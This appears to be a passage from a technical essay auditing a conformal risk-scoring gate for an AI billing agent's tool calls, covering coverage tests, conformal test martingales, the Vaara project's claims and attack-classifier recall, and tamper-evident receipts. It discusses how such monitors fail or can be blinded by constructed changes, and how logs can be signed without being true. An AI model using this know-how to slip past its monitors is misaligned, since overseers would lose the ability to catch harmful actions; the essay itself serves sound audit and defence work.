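For n = 199 and m = 1,000, the standard error is 0.023, so the shortfall is only 1.3 standard errors. A method that works perfectly would cover 870 or fewer of the 1,000 cases about 11% of the time.

| Calibration records | Standard error with 1,000 test calls | 870 covered is below target by |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0.023 | 1.3 standard errors |
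| 1,999 | 0.012 | 2.6 standard errors |
| Variation ignored | 0.0095 | 3.2 standard errors |

The company can measure average coverage more precisely by repeating the test with new calibration sets. Testing more calls against the same set barely helps, because with 199 calibration records the standard error never falls below 0.021. If the company drew a new set every month and coverage on 1,000 calls per set averaged 87% over a year, the shortfall would be about 4.5 standard errors. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend comparing average coverage over many trials with the results of a simulation, and say that a poor match probably means a fault in the implementation.

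The smaller standard error is still useful for estimating the coverage of this particular margin, which is between 85% and 89%. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, but the company gets less than 90% coverage until it recalibrates. According to Marques, 128 records are enough to keep true coverage within five points of 90% with 95% probability, while keeping it within one point takes 3,448.

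Angelopoulos and colleagues note that when many residuals tie, the Beta distribution is only a lower bound on coverage. Coverage well above 90% therefore doesn't indicate a fault, though the scorer may still be missing harms.

### Resampling whole runs

Even the larger standard error is too small if misses cluster within runs. One misleading invoice can cause misses on ten calls in a row. If the 1,000 test calls come from 100 runs of ten, and misses within a run have a correlation of 0.5, the test calls alone contribute a standard error of 0.022 instead of 0.0095.

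The auditor doesn't need to estimate that correlation. A bootstrap by run takes it into account automatically:

1. List the runs in the test period.
2. Draw the same number of runs at random, with replacement, keeping all the calls of each run.
3. Recompute coverage, width, review rate and harm let through.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

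To account for chance in which runs ended up in the calibration set, the auditor also resamples the calibration runs and recomputes the margin each time. An auditor comparing two scorers should use the same resampled runs for both, so that an unusually hard month affects them equally.

Resampling individual runs assumes that they are independent. If a gang sends the same forged invoice to 30 runs, those runs form one campaign, and the auditor should resample whole campaigns instead. If nearly all the month's harms come from three or four campaigns, the auditor can't learn much about the next campaign from any resampling scheme.

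### Testing for lost exchangeability

The coverage test checks a fixed number of past calls, while a conformal test martingale updates as outcomes arrive. *WATCH* (2025) explains the martingale as a series of bets against exchangeability.

1. For each new outcome, compute a p-value: the share of residuals so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the records are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
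2. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$ after each p-value, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the wealth by 2.5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.64 cuts it to 0.63 of its value. Four p-values of 0.04 in a row are enough for an alarm. Under exchangeability the average factor is exactly 1, because

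$$\int_0^1 \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}\,dp=1,$$

so the bettor can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 to 1/20. The company can look at it every day without raising that figure, which isn't true of a coverage test repeated every day.

The best ε depends on the change, so testers usually average the wealth over several values. The bets should depend only on earlier p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026), which comes with the Python package online-cp, points out that a martingale using the full data would stay constant under exchangeability, so it could not detect anything. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes another package, nonconform, that has the same kind of alarm.

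Any such test is slow when harms are rare. Suppose harmful calls always have the largest residuals, and the harm rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Even a bettor who knew this in advance would need about 770 calls on average to reach 20. That takes a little over two days of traffic, plus 30 days for the outcomes to arrive.

The alarm can also go off when nothing has changed. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested such monitors on models that forecast 96 steps ahead, so that consecutive targets share 95 of their 96 values. In simulations without change, the alarm fired in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the targets didn't overlap and in 58 or 59 when they did. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee for a scorer held at the true values. Learning alone can also cause false alarms. On a shuffled stream, which is exchangeable, the monitor fired in all 60 runs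 when the model kept tuning its settings and in one of 60 when it didn't.

A learning model can also hide a real change. Han and colleagues found that such a model adapted to a lasting shift within one forecast horizon, while a frozen copy's errors stayed high. They studied time series, but calls from the same run overlap in much the same way. The billing company should therefore give the test one call per run and compute the residuals with frozen weights.

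The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change that leaves the p-values uniform, so no conformal test martingale can detect it. Overall coverage still holds after such a change, because an interval misses only when the p-value is too small, but coverage within groups may fail. If the scorer got worse on payments and better on lookups in the right proportions, a test on all calls would not detect the change, so payments need a separate test.

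### What Vaara claims and what it reports

Vaara is useful to audit because it is open source and its documentation covers the whole combination of five signals, multiplicative weights, conformal intervals and an adaptive α. The five signals are the agent's record, bursts of activity, stated confidence, the fixed risk of the type of action, and dangerous sequences, such as reading data and then exporting it. Some of these details appear only in the documentation for version 0.5.3, where FACI is the method that adjusts α, so the current code may differ.

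The claims are hard to test as written. Release 2.15.0, from October 2026, still claims coverage for any input distribution, but its front page doesn't include a value for α. The older formula is stated in terms of "true risk", which outcome records cannot confirm. The regret bound appears only as an order of growth, √(T log N), without a constant, a loss function or a learning rate, so no finite log could disprove it.

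Readers can check one figure in the current release by reasoning alone. On a fresh installation, the first call to a function that transfers funds scores 0.275, with an interval from 0.085 to 0.465. With no recorded outcomes, split conformal prediction would give the whole range from 0 to 1. The narrower interval must therefore come from something else, perhaps a preset width or synthetic records, and it carries no coverage guarantee for real calls until real outcomes arrive. The interval also determines how the call is handled. The default cut-offs are now 0.55 for allowing and 0.85 for blocking, so the transfer runs. Under version 0.5.3's cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, it would have gone to a person.

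For companies that don't yet have enough records of their own, version 0.5.3 includes a generator of synthetic traces from benign, careless and adversarial agents, advertised as allowing calibration "in minutes instead of hours". As with any synthetic records, the resulting margin fits the generated calls and may not fit the company's real ones.

The recall of 84.7% at 4.1% false positives, mentioned earlier, comes from an optional classifier that users have to install separately. So does the 66.8% recall reported in Vaara 0.64.0 for attacks written by models absent from the training data. Neither figure measures the intervals, and both are out of date. Vaara's reported recall is now 85.6% at 5.1% false positives, and 86.3% on 5,600 attacks written by Qwen2.5-72B, a model that didn't contribute to the training data. An earlier classifier, v9, catches 67.4% of those same attacks. According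 to the release notes, the old 66.8% came from v8, although version 0.64.0 listed it beside the results for v9.

These rates come from a test set in which more than half the entries were attacks, judging by the reported error margins. At the billing assistant's harm rate of 1%, a scorer with the same rates would catch about 86 of the month's 100 harmful calls and raise about 505 false alarms. It would still be a good filter, though only about one in seven flagged calls would be harmful.

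The classifier in version 0.5.3 was compared with a "heuristic" that caught 39% of attacks and flagged 62% of benign calls. Vaara's documentation doesn't say whether this heuristic was the five-signal score. If it was, the score ranked calls worse than chance on that test, and reweighting would have had to improve it a lot to make it useful.

The release page leaves most of the audit's questions open.

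| Question | What it states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the intervals contain the outcome? | Lists distribution-free coverage as a property | A measured rate, an α and a number of calls |
| How do the weights learn? | Multiplicative weights that adapt to outcomes | The loss and the learning rate |
| What happens to blocked calls? | Example code reports outcomes for allowed calls only | How blocked calls enter learning and calibration |
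| How does the calibration set stay current? | Real outcomes narrow the interval | Its size, an age limit, and whether new weights lead to new residuals |
| Does reweighting help? | The scorer learns which signals predict outcomes | A comparison with equal weights |

The results of Vaara's first benchmark, on 77 synthetic traces, likewise include detection rates and list coverage without a number. The repository's formal specification, source code and benchmark files may answer some of the questions the front page leaves open, so an auditor would have to read them next. The project's command for reproducing its benchmarks covers the classifier figures.

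Because the code is public, anyone can also measure the coverage. A simple test would feed the scorer independent calls with outcomes from a known distribution until it has 199 outcomes, then compare coverage on the next 1,000 calls with the beta-binomial range. A second test would report outcomes only for allowed calls, as the example code does, and measure how far coverage over all calls falls.

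Vaara has a shadow mode that suits such an audit on real traffic. It scores and records every call but blocks nothing, so the company can observe the outcomes of calls that the gate would have held. The project suggests running shadow mode for a few days before turning on enforcement. For the billing assistant, only about ten harms would occur in three days, and most would still be undiscovered by then. Shadow mode would also prevent none of them, so payments need another safeguard while it runs.

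### What a tamper-evident log can prove

An audit is unreliable if the company can edit the log. In a hash chain, each record contains a short fingerprint of the previous one, so changing a record breaks every later link. The chain alone doesn't stop someone with the signing key from rebuilding the whole chain with different contents. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) specifies a signed record for each decision, another for its execution, and several checks that outsiders can run without access to the company's systems.

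| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Nobody has changed the receipt since a key holder signed it | Whether its contents are true |
| Link between receipts | This execution belongs to that decision | Whether the action did harm |
| Sequence numbers | A receipt is missing from the middle | Receipts missing from the end, unless a sealed total or a timestamp fixes the count |
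| Timestamp | The receipt existed by a stated time | A great deal, if the company runs the time server itself |
| Stated boundary | Which calls the gate could see | Calls that went around it |

Timestamps from an independent authority matter most for coverage, because they can prove that the company committed to an interval before the outcome was known, provided the receipt contains the interval. Sirkkavaara's list of fields for a decision includes the risk score and the two cut-offs, but not the interval, α, signal ratings or weights. If a receipt showed a score of 0.40, a cut-off of 0.55 and a decision to escalate, the reader couldn't tell whether the upper end of the interval justified escalating. The company can store the missing values in the evidence record that the receipt refers to.

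The execution receipt records whether the action ran and commits to the tool's result. It has no field for harm discovered later. The double refund would have a valid receipt, and so would an outcome of 0 that the company's code reported a second after the payment. According to the project's verification page, a passing check doesn't establish "that the signed statement is true".

Only a check against outside sources, such as bank statements, suppliers and customers, can show whether the recorded outcomes are correct. A tamper-evident log makes this check stronger if the company seals the month's outcomes with an outside timestamp before the auditor draws a random sample, because the company then can't correct the chosen records. If the auditor checks 300 calls and finds them all harmless, the upper limit on the rate of unrecorded harm is 0.99%. That would still allow nearly 100 unrecorded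 harms a month, as many as the assistant's known harms. Lowering the limit to about ten a month requires 3,000 checks, or fewer if the auditor concentrates them on payments and refunds.
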